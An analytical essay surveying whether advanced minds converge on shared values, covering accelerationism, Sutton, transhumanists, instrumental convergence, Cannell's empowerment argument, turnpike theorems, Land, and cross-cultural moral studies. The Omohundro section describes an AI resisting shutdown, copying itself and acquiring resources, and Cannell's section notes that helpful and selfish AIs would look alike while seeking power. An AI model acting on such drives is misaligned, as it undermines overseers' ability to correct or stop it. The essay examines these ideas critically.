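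De Garis's Cosmists come close to taking their values from evolution, since they see artilects as its next step and think creating them matters more than human survival. But their values depend more on their ranking of minds by intelligence. They would presumably not sacrifice human survival for a new bacterium, however well it reproduced. De Garis's prediction also counts against the idea that all capable agents would reach the same morality. His Cosmists and Terrans have the same evidence and understand each other's arguments, but he still expects them to disagree strongly enough to fight.

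### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an internet movement for faster technological progress, especially in AI. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as Beff Jezos, and a writer known as Bayeslord set out its principles in 2022. They relied on work by the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy can tend to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. They treated life as one result of this tendency, and companies, markets and civilisations as later results. Because civilisations that capture more energy can grow and spread, Verdon and Bayeslord expected larger and more intelligent civilisations to prevail. They wanted people to follow what they called the "will of the universe", which is also the title of a 1928 essay by Tsiolkovsky.

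This is the clearest recent example of treating evolution as the standard of good. But the physics is not enough to support the movement's claims. England's proposal concerns how certain physical systems behave, and scientists still debate how much of life it explains. Even if it explained all of life, it would not show which outcomes are better. Few accelerationists would prefer a forest fire to the forest, even though the fire dissipates energy much faster.

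The appeal to a will of the universe also faces a dilemma. If growth is bound to happen, it doesn't need anyone's help, and if it does need help, people can refuse, so they need a reason to give it. Accelerationists can reply, much as Heylighen and Turchin did, that groups that refuse will lose out to groups that don't. But that justifies keeping up with rivals, not going as fast as possible. The founders also wanted to spread consciousness to the stars. Many people share that aim, but it comes from valuing consciousness, and thermodynamics gives no reason to value it.

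Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training computers by trial and error, argues without relying on thermodynamics that succession to AI, or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. He explained why to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He reasoned that no government or organisation represents a unified human view of how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

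Sutton had been more cautious in an earlier set of slides, *Creating Human-level AI*. He put the probability that human-level AI would happen, if it was possible, at about 90 per cent, and said it was not inevitable because humanity might destroy itself first. The first step of his later argument also has a gap, because countries can restrict one technology, as they have with nuclear weapons, without agreeing on how the world should be run. His answer in the slides was that AI offers too much value to too many independent actors for anyone to forbid or control it.

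Only the last of the four steps resembles natural selection. Sutton expects evolution as we know it to lose its importance. He told Patel that humans, animals and plants are replicators, meaning that they can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for instance, have intelligent children without understanding intelligence. Designers will understand the minds they build, so they will be able to change them in new ways and at different speeds. Eventually AIs may design other AIs without any copying. Sutton counts this shift from replication to design as one of the four great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars from dust, of planets, and of life.

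In *The future of AI*, a lecture given on 10 February, Sutton (2026) called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. According to the lecture's abstract, if we view AI this way, we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Sutton moves quickly here from what will happen to what is good. People often accept something inevitable, such as growing old, without thinking it good or being proud of it.

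Sutton has other, better reasons. He told Patel that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so working out how intelligence works would be a great success. He also thinks humanity's record is poor enough that he is open to change, and that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring. Patel replied that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of them. He added that a Russian who was unhappy under the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was coming.

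When Patel said that AIs should have "prosocial values", Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel doubted it, but thought that parents could still teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton agreed that teaching general principles was reasonable, but added that change should be voluntary. He expected children to keep developing values that seem strange to their parents. This falls far short of a universal morality. His call for voluntary change also fits badly with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people who don't want to be succeeded could not prevent it by refusing.

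Sutton does not think a good outcome is guaranteed. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), a report of a lecture he gave in Singapore, quotes him calling cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world". He argued in the lecture that AIs, like people, will not cooperate if they grow up in a world where cooperation is not rational, so humans should change that world. In his slides, he called for laws and customs that would let humans and AIs share power, and argued that enslaving AIs would be morally wrong and would probably fail. So although he calls succession inevitable, a good outcome depends on cooperation, which he values for reasons that do not come from evolution.

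### Replacing natural selection

Max More, a philosopher who helped found modern transhumanism, wants people to direct their own development. In 1990, he defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies that seek to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form, with "life-promoting principles and values" guiding that evolution. He later made self-direction one of the principles of his Extropian movement, which advocated boundless improvement through reason and technology. He regards human nature as one point on an evolutionary pathway and thinks no one owes it allegiance.

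He made the same point more playfully in *A Letter to Mother Nature* (1999). He thanks nature for what it has made of us, complains that it did a poor job in many ways, and announces a series of amendments to the human constitution, beginning with an end to ageing and death. Even if More's wish to direct himself is also a product of evolution, it does not follow that nature still controls him, because people can use some evolved desires to restrain others, as a smoker does when she quits for her health. She is not obliged to do whatever else evolution favoured just because her desire to be healthy evolved.

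Self-direction leaves open what people should choose. Thomas argues that the idea of enhancement requires a ranking of better and worse, and that transhumanists often avoid defending one by leaving the decision to individuals. Individual choices can produce results that no individual wants. For example, if tall people have an advantage, many parents may choose to have tall children, and the advantage will then disappear.

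The British philosopher David Pearce has a definite answer to the question of what to choose. His website, HedWeb, locates value in a distinctive kind of experience, which biology can in principle maximise, and defends a form of utilitarianism that gives priority to reducing suffering. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, looks forward to parents choosing their children's genes and replacing the "blind" genetic roulette of natural selection. He describes the violent tendencies that humans inherited from their ancestors as "legacy malware". In his view, keeping human nature as it is would be the greatest threat to the future of sentient life. (Nick Bostrom, in *Transhumanist Values*, more mildly calls human nature a "half-baked beginning".)

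An experiment with mice illustrates why Pearce prefers design to natural selection. The neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene that affects a receptor in the brain. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a future human who makes the same change and then adjusts another gene, SCN9A, to reduce the pain. Natural selection would keep this combination only if it helped people reproduce, whereas a designer could choose it because it made life better. A designer could also create combinations that natural selection cannot reach because the intermediate steps would be unfit. Pearce concedes that most of the risks of such editing are still unknown, and that there will probably be accidents and personal tragedies.

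Pearce does not expect selection to stop, however. He writes that parents' choices will be "a novel kind of selection pressure", and he expects it to favour happiness because nobody wants to give birth to a "low-status depressive". That may be so, but a parent who worries about status might also choose a ruthless child. The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if people had no children. Pearce replies that selection pressure must defeat this plan, presumably because the next generation would come only from people who rejected it. The same reasoning would threaten Pearce's own plan if his contented people had fewer children than everyone else.

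### How common is the assumption?

Of the writers discussed here, only the founders of effective accelerationism clearly take their standard of good from evolution, though they also value consciousness. De Garis's Cosmists come close to doing the same. Kurzweil, Smart, Goertzel, Moravec and Sutton are hopeful about where evolution or technology is heading, but they judge that direction by standards they already hold. Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky, More and Pearce want to overrule natural selection. Cannell was therefore wrong if he meant that transhumanists and cosmists generally derive morality from evolution, but closer to the truth if he meant that they expect advanced minds to agree. Tsiolkovsky and Smart clearly expected this, and Goertzel expected such minds at least to avoid pointless goals.

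| Writer | Role of evolution | Main standard of good |
|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationism | Sets values | Growth in energy use and intelligence |
| De Garis's Cosmists | Partly sets values | Greater intelligence |
| Kurzweil | Tends towards good | Love, beauty, knowledge and creativity |
| Smart | Tends towards good | Ethics and empathy |
| Goertzel | Tends towards good | Joy, growth and choice |
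| Moravec | Produces worthy heirs | Kinship with our "mind children" |
| Sutton | Gives way to design, which he welcomes | Understanding and voluntary cooperation |
| Fedorov | Should be overruled | Christian duty to the dead |
| Tsiolkovsky | Should be overruled | Happiness of all feeling matter |
| More | Should be overruled | Self-direction |
| Pearce | Should be overruled | Less suffering and more happiness |

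## The argument that long planning horizons make all goals act alike

Cannell expected advanced minds to agree because he thought long planning horizons would lead them all to the same strategy. He wrote that "they become cosmists", meaning that they would put everything they had into expanding their intelligence. A paperclip maximiser would do so to make more paperclips later, and a machine that wanted people to be happy would do so to make them happier later. He thought both would produce the same expanding mass of computation for the foreseeable future.

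A weaker form of this idea, now common in discussions of AI, is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as survival and resources. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out, the thesis would let us make some predictions about an agent without knowing its final goals, provided it was minimally rational in choosing its means. For example, if we know only that a woman is about to cross a desert, we can predict that she will want water, whether she is visiting her sister or looking for oil. Cannell went further in thinking that a far-sighted agent would do nothing but pursue these shared means for an extremely long time.

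### Goal system zero, universal instrumental values and basic drives

Several people had reached similar conclusions before him. Richard Hollerith, who wrote about possible goals for superintelligent machines, called his version "goal system zero". A reader quoted it in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about reasoning, where Marcello and others were debating a related proposal. An agent with this goal system makes the process that carries out its goals more secure and robust. Hollerith expected this to involve sending machines away from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light, and building vast computing capacity. The agent also improves its model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology. None of this depends on the agent's goals, just as an explorer could buy a ship and learn to navigate before deciding where to sail.

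The proposal under debate came from the blogger Roko, who was looking for values that did not depend on anyone's point of view. He picked out things that almost any agent would pursue as a means to its goals, such as creativity, and called them universal instrumental values. A critic, Carl, objected that agents with different goals would not want one another to succeed. An agent that wants to maximize suffering, for example, has no reason to welcome the growing power of one that wants to minimize it. Roko replied that his wording had been ambiguous, and that he meant each of a very large set of agents, considered in isolation, would reach the same conclusion about what to do.

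His clarification applies to every version of the argument. Agents can act alike without being allies. Two companies, for example, may use identical strategies to win the same customers, and the more closely their strategies match, the fiercer their rivalry may be.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used economics to make the best-known version of the argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he imagined a robot built only to play chess. Unless its makers took special precautions, he argued, it would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, because it can't win games when it is off and could win more with extra computing power. He also expected it to improve itself and to protect its goal, because if it came to prefer gardening, it would play less chess than it now wants to. Finally, he expected it to make its preferences consistent. An agent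 that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea may pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink it started with.

Omohundro described these drives as tendencies that will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Tyler, who took part in the debate about Roko, gave as an exception a machine that would not grow indefinitely because it had a built-in instruction to turn itself off in 2100.

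Tyler regarded Roko's values, Hollerith's goal system and Omohundro's drives as much the same as his own "God's utility function", but his version is rather different. The phrase comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in *River Out of Eden* (1995) imagined that a divine engineer had made living creatures, asked what the engineer was trying to maximise, and answered that it was the survival of DNA. Tyler, in *God's Utility Function*, answered that living things maximise the production of entropy, roughly the conversion of concentrated, useful energy into dispersed heat. He argued that trees grow tall to reach the sun's energy first and degrade it sooner, and that the fusion reactor people are building in France will speed up the process further.

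This is a theory about what evolution produces, and a tree produces entropy without planning anything. An expanding civilisation would also use a lot of energy, so the two ideas make similar predictions for a while. But a patient planner has a reason to save fuel. Tyler himself noted that organisms store resources for future shortages, in fat, batteries and reservoirs. An agent with a long enough horizon might want to put out any star whose light was going unused, to save the hydrogen for later.

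Cannell said he had not seen Hollerith's posts when he formed his view. Several people reached the idea separately, which counts somewhat in its favour, but most of them read the same few websites and may have started from the same assumptions.

### Cannell's board game

Hollerith, Omohundro and Cannell all expect an agent serious about the distant future to first gain control of a great deal of space, matter and energy. Otherwise it may never get to pursue its goals, for example because hostile aliens destroy it. Cannell's opponent in the 2011 discussion said he understood the reasoning, but thought it still left a wide range of possible results, many of them bad for people. Cannell answered that the range was "singularly narrow", and illustrated this with a board game.

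In Cannell's version of chess or go, the winner may arrange the pieces on the board however it likes, including those captured during play. One machine wants them to form a smiling face, and another might want them in order of size. Neither can arrange the pieces until it wins, and captured pieces will be as useful then as surviving ones, so neither has any reason to change its moves to suit the arrangement it wants. Cannell argued that at the limits of intelligence both would simply play the best moves, so someone who watched the whole game could not tell which machine wanted the face.

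Even here, the machines might choose different moves if two are equally certain to win, although their wishes give them no reason to. The example also depends heavily on its rules. Captured pieces come back, so a player can sacrifice them without losing anything it cares about, and the game ends, so the winner can stop competing and enjoy its victory.

Cannell left open whether the moves would be desirable from our present perspective, which he called a much more important and complex question. He also suggested what might follow the game. Some physicists have speculated that black holes can give rise to new universes. If so, he thought, a superintelligence would best serve its long-term goals by creating universes with the properties it wanted. The paperclip maximiser and the machine that cared about happiness would then begin to act differently, after acting alike for a very long time.

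### A stock that doubles

A small model shows why a distant goal so strongly affects what an agent does now. Suppose a stock of one unit doubles at each step for ten steps, and its owner cares only about the final amount. Ada plans to spend her final stock on a choir, and Ben plans to spend his on building a football ground.

If they leave the stocks alone, each grows to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 units by step 10. At step 3, each owner has 8 units. If Ada spends one of hers on a singer, the other 7 double seven more times and she finishes with 896 units, 128 fewer than if she had spent nothing. In general, spending a unit at step t reduces the final stock by 2¹⁰⁻ᵗ units, so the loss falls to 2 at step 9 and to 1 at step 10. Ada and Ben therefore both spend nothing until step 10. Their accounts match until then, although she loves music and he loves football.

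A longer horizon strengthens the effect. Over twenty steps, a unit spent at step 3 costs 131,072 units at the end, and Ada and Ben act alike for twice as long. (If the horizon were literally infinite, there would be no last step, and neither of them would ever spend anything.)

The model also assumes that Ada and Ben are perfectly patient. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a benefit one period later compared with the same benefit now. Ada and Ben have a discount factor of 1. If Ada also enjoyed singing at step 3 for its own sake, she might think it worth what she would give up.

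### The turnpike theorem

With only one kind of good, Ada and Ben have nothing to disagree about until they spend it. A real economy has many kinds, so someone who wants a cathedral might stockpile stone, while someone who wants a fleet might stockpile timber. Economists have found that, under certain conditions, the two still act alike most of the time.

Suppose a village makes grain and tools. Each sack of grain and each tool takes a quarter of a sack and a quarter of a tool to make, and anything the villagers don't use rots or rusts before the next step. They start with one sack and one tool, enough to make four things in any combination. If they make two of each, they can make eight things at the next step and sixteen at the one after. If they make three sacks and one tool, the single tool limits them to four things next time, and the village stops growing.

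If the villagers want as much grain as possible after ten steps, favouring grain at every step would be a serious mistake.

| Step | Equal amounts until the last step | Three sacks for every tool until the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 sack, 1 tool | 1 sack, 1 tool |
| 1 | 2 sacks, 2 tools | 3 sacks, 1 tool |
| 2 | 4 sacks, 4 tools | 3 sacks, 1 tool |
| 9 | 512 sacks, 512 tools | 3 sacks, 1 tool |
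| 10 | 2,048 sacks | 4 sacks |

A neighbouring village that wanted only tools should do exactly the same for nine steps and then make 2,048 tools.

Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described this pattern in 1958 and compared it to driving on a turnpike, an American toll motorway. Back roads may be quicker for a short trip, but on a long one it's quicker to drive to the motorway, stay on it for most of the journey and leave it near the end, even if it doesn't run straight towards the destination. Two drivers bound for different towns may therefore share almost the whole route.

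Roy Radner proved a general version in 1961. It assumes an economy in which everything is made from the previous step's stock by methods that never change. Doubling all the inputs must double the outputs, and any two methods must be usable at the same time. One mix of goods must allow faster growth than any other. The planner must start with some of every good and be free to discard any surplus. She must also care only about the final stock, value a doubled stock twice as much, and place some value on the fastest-growing mix.

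Under these conditions, the best plan stays close to the fastest-growing mix in all but a limited number of steps. For any tolerance, the plan departs from the mix by more than that tolerance in at most N steps, where N depends on the tolerance, the starting stock and the planner's wishes, but not on the length of the plan. If N is 20 for one planner and 30 for another, then both will be close to the same mix at the same time in at least 950 of 1,000 steps.

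The proof resembles the comparison between the two columns of the table. Radner valued the stocks at a special set of prices, which we can take to be all above zero. At these prices, a stock in the fastest-growing mix multiplies in value by some factor ρ at each step, and a stock outside the tolerance multiplies by at most a smaller factor, ρ − δ. A plan that spends N of its T steps outside the tolerance can therefore multiply its starting value by at most

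ρᵀ⁻ᴺ · (ρ − δ)ᴺ = ρᵀ · (1 − δ/ρ)ᴺ.

Each additional step outside shrinks the result by the same proportion. In the village, ρ is 2, and a stock of three sacks to one tool grows by a factor of only 1, so each step that begins with such a stock halves the final harvest. The planner could instead discard whatever doesn't fit the mix at the start and keep to the mix until the end. She would then lose a fixed share of the possible total, however long the plan is. Once N is large enough, N steps outside would lose more than this, so the best plan never spends that many steps outside.

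Radner's theorem gives Cannell's claim a precise meaning and shows that planners can follow the same path even if they have no goals in common. But it is narrower than his claim, because it assumes a planner who has no rivals and invents nothing, in an economy that can grow without limit. Other turnpike theorems, which cover planners who enjoy consumption along the way, are less useful to Cannell. They show that planners with the same tastes but different starting stocks end up on the same path, but that path usually depends on their tastes.

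### Empowerment

Cannell's later *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) proposes that nearly all long-term goals lead an agent to seek empowerment, roughly its power to influence the future. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a mathematical measure of empowerment in 2005. They observed that a bacterium in a sugary place, a chimpanzee with high status and a person with money all have more options than they would otherwise.

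Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, define the empowerment of an agent in state s, looking h steps ahead, as

Eₕ(s) = max I(S′; A | s), with the maximum over all distributions P(a | s).

Here A is a sequence of h actions that the agent fixes in advance, and S′ is the state of the world when the sequence ends. P(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses sequence a. I is the mutual information between A and S′, the average amount by which learning the agent's choice reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. The maximum is over all possible distributions P(a | s), so the formula measures how much influence the agent's actions could have, whatever it decides to do with them. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

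The formula is simpler in a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions always has the same result. Once we know the actions, we know the later state. The mutual information is then our uncertainty about that state before we learn the actions, which is greatest when every reachable state is equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. A cat that can get into any of 8 rooms has 3 bits of empowerment. If someone shuts all but 2 of the rooms, it has 1 bit, and if it can't move at all, it has 0.

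Chance reduces empowerment. A reliable light switch gives its user 1 bit of empowerment, because she can choose between light and darkness. If the lamp does the opposite of what she wants one time in ten, she has only about 0.53 bits, and if it comes on at random regardless of the switch, she has none. A dead agent has no influence either, so an agent that maximises its empowerment will try to stay alive.

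Cannell argues that as the planning horizon grows, the best long-term plans for almost all reasonable goals merge into one "golden path", and that empowerment estimates how far along it an agent is. An AI that wanted to help people and one that cared only about itself would at first do much the same things, because both would need power. Their plans would diverge only later. Cannell saw this as partly bad news, because nobody could tell the two apart by what they said or did. Even if two agents had exactly the same goal, each would at first seek power for itself, because each has its own view of the world and its own means of acting on it.

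However, he thought convergence would make it easier to build a safe AI. Its designers would not have to teach it everything that people value, because it could help people in the long run simply by increasing their empowerment.

In this version, Cannell argued that natural selection produced brains that mostly pursue empowerment. He estimated that people have children about 100 billion "clock cycles" after their own birth, taking the brain's fastest rhythms as 100 cycles a second and the parent's age as 32 years, or about a billion seconds. No brain could plan for reproduction in detail over so many cycles, but health, knowledge, allies and status help in reaching almost any distant goal, including reproduction. If he already had something like this in mind in 2011, it would explain why he called a claim about planning "evolutionary", since reproductive success, like making paperclips, would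 be a distant goal pursued through empowerment.

The experimental evidence comes mainly from simulations. According to Cannell's essay, artificial agents that seek only empowerment move to the centres of rooms and mazes, use keys and escape from predators. Tim Franzmeyer and his colleagues built an assistant that tried to keep as many choices as possible open to another agent, the leader, without knowing what the leader wanted. In a simple grid world, the assistant's behaviour depended on how far ahead it planned. With a longer planning horizon, it opened a door for the leader and moved out of the way, so the leader could reach a large reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter one, it blocked the leader's path to stop it from entering a tunnel where it would have few options. Cannell acknowledges that the worlds in such experiments are simple and that the agents often know in advance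 how those worlds work.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani are more cautious about how well empowerment serves particular goals. Seeking it sometimes produces the same behaviour as pursuing an ordinary task, such as keeping a pendulum or a bicycle upright. But it is often not the best way to do a specific task, and committing to a goal can reduce an agent's empowerment, as when a woman who practises the violin for six hours a day gives up other careers. They expect empowerment to be most useful when goals change often and unexpectedly. Cannell could answer that they measure it over a fixed number of steps, and that the conflict would fade over a longer horizon.

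Cannell accepts that there is a conflict in the short term. When a commenter suggested that an AI devoted to someone's empowerment would want her to accumulate resources and never spend them, he agreed that long-term thinking favours saving. He conceded that his approach meant giving up short-term benefits for long-term ones, and that people's core values might change as they became posthuman. He suggested that an AI could use what it had learned about human values for the near future and empowerment for the distant future. He made an exception for sexual attraction, since organisms that valued only empowerment would never mate.

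### Turning shared means into ends

Ada and Ben still have different goals while their accounts match, and so do the two machines at the chessboard. But some people have treated the shared means as ends in themselves. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the torturer O'Brien tells his prisoner that the Party seeks power for its own sake. Roko made a more appealing proposal, that we adopt as terminal values whatever a large majority of agents would do instrumentally. He thought this would make our values more objective.

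Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose post had started the 2008 debate, compared this to noticing that every intelligent agent finds travel useful, and then driving around without a destination. Marcello suggested that destroying all agents with different goals might also be a universal instrumental value, and bet that Roko had not considered it. Roko replied that he would give an AI the values people already have, not these universal ones. He wanted to formalize the philosophy of transhumanism, and thought perhaps he should call the values "objectively canonical" instead of objectively right.

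After long thought, Roko concluded that Yudkowsky's criticism was largely correct. Someone who finds a value compelling because it is universal is expressing a preference for universality, which other agents may not share. He now called the concept of objective morality nonsense. He still considered the exercise useful because it had spelled out a common theme in transhumanist thought, which he named "techno-worship", so that the criticism applied to that theme as well.

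The British philosopher Nick Land defends a more radical view in his essay *Against Orthogonality*. He rejects the orthogonality thesis, which, much like Hume's view, allows almost any level of intelligence to go with almost any final goal. Land points out that people who accept the thesis also accept Omohundro's drives. They regard self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources as means to some further goal, whereas Land thinks these drives are the only real purposes. On his view, the distinction between means and ends disappears in a sufficiently advanced intelligence, which uses its intelligence to become more intelligent and needs no other goal.

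He supports this by claiming that every end nature has produced began as a means that grew out of proportion. There is a good deal of truth in this. People enjoy food, sex and status for their own sake, and natural selection favoured these desires because they helped our ancestors leave descendants. Cannell likewise thinks that evolution gave animals curiosity and a liking for fun as rough substitutes for empowerment. But once a means has become an end, it can stop serving its original function. People buy sweet drinks with no calories, and couples use contraception. So the same history also shows that one process can produce many different ends, which is awkward for the view that there is really only one.

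Land's other main argument is that a machine devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete machines with any other goal. Roko was recommending a choice, and could withdraw the recommendation when he stopped believing in it, but Land thinks competition will leave us no choice. He dismisses the objection that such a machine would be disastrous for humanity, because disliking a prediction is no evidence that it is false. That is a fair reply to someone who doubts the prediction, but not to someone who believes it and wants to prevent it from coming true.

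## The argument that selection for cooperation produces a common morality

Land expects competition to favour minds that pursue intelligence for its own sake. Other writers expect it to favour trustworthy minds, because rules against robbing and cheating make living together worthwhile. If only a few kinds of rule do this, social species on any planet should develop similar rules independently, much as octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens because there are few good ways to form an image.

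### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a weaver and a farmer trade by leaving sealed sacks at a crossroads. Each can fill his sack with the goods he promised (cooperate) or with straw (defect). The table gives the weaver's score, and the farmer is scored the same way.

| | Farmer sends grain | Farmer sends straw |
|---|---|---|
| Weaver sends cloth | 3 | 0 |
| Weaver sends straw | 5 | 1 |

The weaver does better by sending straw whatever the farmer does, scoring 5 instead of 3 if the farmer is honest and 1 instead of 0 if the farmer also sends straw. The farmer can reason the same way, so both send straw and score 1, although they would have scored 3 each if both had been honest. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

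The problem changes if the two may trade again. Suppose that after each exchange there is the same chance, w, of another. The farmer plays tit for tat, which means he sends grain the first time and then copies whatever the weaver did last. The weaver can expect the following totals.

| Weaver's plan | Scores | Expected total | Total if w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 3, 3, 3, 3… | 3 / (1 − w) | 30 |
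| Always cheats | 5, 1, 1, 1… | 5 + w / (1 − w) | 14 |
| Cheats every other time | 5, 0, 5, 0… | 5 / (1 − w²) | 26.3 |

Against tit for tat, honesty does at least as well as constant cheating when w is 1/2 or more, and at least as well as cheating every other time when w is 2/3 or more. No other plan can beat the best of these three, because tit for tat responds only to the last move. So once w reaches 2/3, which means an average of three exchanges, nobody can gain by cheating someone who plays tit for tat. Here w works like the discount factor in the case of Ada and Ben, and agents with different goals again behave alike when they take a long view.

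Permanent cheating is also stable, however large w is. If everyone else always sends straw, a newcomer who plays tit for tat scores 0 in his first exchange with each of them and 1 in every later one, so his total against each is 1 less than they score with each other.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton looked for a way out of this trap in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) and showed that reciprocity can get started in an asocial world, for instance if a few newcomers deal partly with each other. When the chance that two players will meet again (w) is 0.9, two people playing tit for tat score 30 each, one of them scores 9 against a cheat, and two cheats score 10 each. The newcomers therefore do better than the cheats around them if more than one in 21 of their exchanges are with each other. Cheats can't invade an honest population in the same way,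 because cheats who stick together score 10 while everyone else scores 30.

This asymmetry is a good reason to expect reciprocity to spread, though it may not last. Where everyone plays tit for tat, people who always cooperate do just as well, so their numbers can grow by chance, and cheats can then exploit them.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod also compared many strategies at once by inviting game theorists to send him computer programs. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, each match lasted 200 rounds, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, came first. It can never outscore its opponent in a single match, but it drew long runs of cooperation from most of the programs it met. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first. Axelrod published the results and invited entries for a second tournament,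 which tit for tat also won.

Nobody can replicate the tournaments in full, but the code of the 63 programs in the second one survives. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes a way to run that code through modern software without guessing what the programmers intended.

How well a strategy does depends on its opponents. Axelrod worked out that a program more forgiving than tit for tat, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th because other programs exploited its delay in retaliating. Mistakes can also lower scores. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting from then on, averaging 2.5 points a round instead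 of 3.

Looking back in *Citation Classic Commentary*, Axelrod (1992) claimed only that cooperation based on reciprocity can emerge and remain stable "provided the shadow of the future is long enough". This is weaker than claiming that such cooperation must emerge, or that it will take the same form everywhere.

### Seven rules in sixty societies

Reciprocity solves only one of the problems of living together. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used game theory and evolutionary biology to identify seven types of cooperation, and matched each with a moral value (shown here in parentheses). People help relatives, who share their genes (family values), coordinate with their group (group loyalty), and return favours and injuries (reciprocity). They also have four ways to avoid a destructive fight. One rival can display his strength (bravery) and the other give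 way (respect for superiors), or they can divide what they both want (fairness) or leave it with whoever had it first (property rights). Curry and his colleagues predicted that people in every culture would consider all seven good.

Their sample was a standard set of 60 societies from six regions of the world, each with at least 1,200 pages of description by anthropologists. Two of the authors read 3,460 paragraphs, most of them about ethics and norms, and a third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 that seemed relevant. After settling their disagreements, they had 962 observations of how people judged the seven kinds of conduct, and 961 of those judgements were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who reportedly admired a person who stole openly, because it showed he was not afraid of other people's power. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk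 respected property.

This lack of disapproval counts against the view that morals vary without limit. The approval is somewhat weaker evidence, because the coders could count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a favourable judgement. On average, a society's records contained only 4.4 of the seven values. Fairness appeared in just 9 societies, partly because the coders counted sharing only when it settled or prevented a dispute. Societies with more paragraphs in the records tended to show more of the values, so many of the missing values were probably present but unrecorded.

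The study could not measure how strongly people held a value or which one they put first. Curry and his colleagues had the impression that some societies ranked family above group and others did the reverse, and that some insisted on revenge while others cared more about keeping the peace. This matters for a universal morality because two peoples can share all seven values and still disagree about whether a man should avenge his brother.

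### A machine reading of 256 societies

To cover more societies, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to count moral words. They listed words for each of the seven values and for the corresponding vices, such as "clan" for family and "cowardly" for a lack of heroism. They then searched for these words in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies, including the original 60. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each value appeared.

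| Value | 60 societies, read by people | Same 60, read by computer | Other 196, read by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (for the computer, also generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Respect | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The computer found most of the values in most societies, with only small differences between regions and between ways of making a living. But it overcounted. Among the paragraphs that people had already coded, it marked 579 as about family values, while the human readers had marked 138. The computer's 579 included 110 of those 138, so about four in five of its positive results were wrong. Alfano and colleagues argue that the overcount was probably similar in the other 196 societies, because the moral words were about as common there, and that the values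 are therefore about as common too. This inference is reasonable, but it makes the larger study's result depend on the smaller study.

Another reason it depends on the smaller study is that counting words can't distinguish praise from blame. "Helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. When the researchers read some of the paragraphs, they found awkward cases. One ethnographer reported that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt, while another reported that they see no moral obligation to reciprocate. The !Kung San of southern Africa attached no value to fighting, and their heroes were healers.

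Newer work has mostly concerned methods of analysing texts. Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary for the same theory from crowdsourced readers' judgements and compared it with earlier ones on texts such as news reports and presidential speeches. In *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists*, Feder (2025) questioned whether theories of this kind cover the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies. He looked for categories in ancient lists of acts said to bring divine punishment, without starting from a theory of what morality is for.

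### Morals that don't seem to be about cooperation

Several scholars raised a similar doubt in comments published with the 60-society study. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that showing that people moralise cooperation is not enough, because the theory also requires that they moralise nothing else. People everywhere care about sex and about how others treat the dead. Bloom thought it hardly plausible that people outraged at a man caught having sex with a pig are upset because he is a bad cooperator. Curry and colleagues replied that people moralise disgust only where it helps with a problem of cooperation, as when an unburied corpse could spread disease, but this explains concern about the dead better than it explains outrage about the pig.

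Bloom also wondered what could prove the theory wrong. Curry and his colleagues allow that people may condemn a cooperative act if it gets in the way of larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. They explained the open theft among the Chuuk similarly, as respect for strength overriding respect for property. The explanation may be right, but if any exception can be explained as a conflict between two of the seven values, very few findings could count against the theory.

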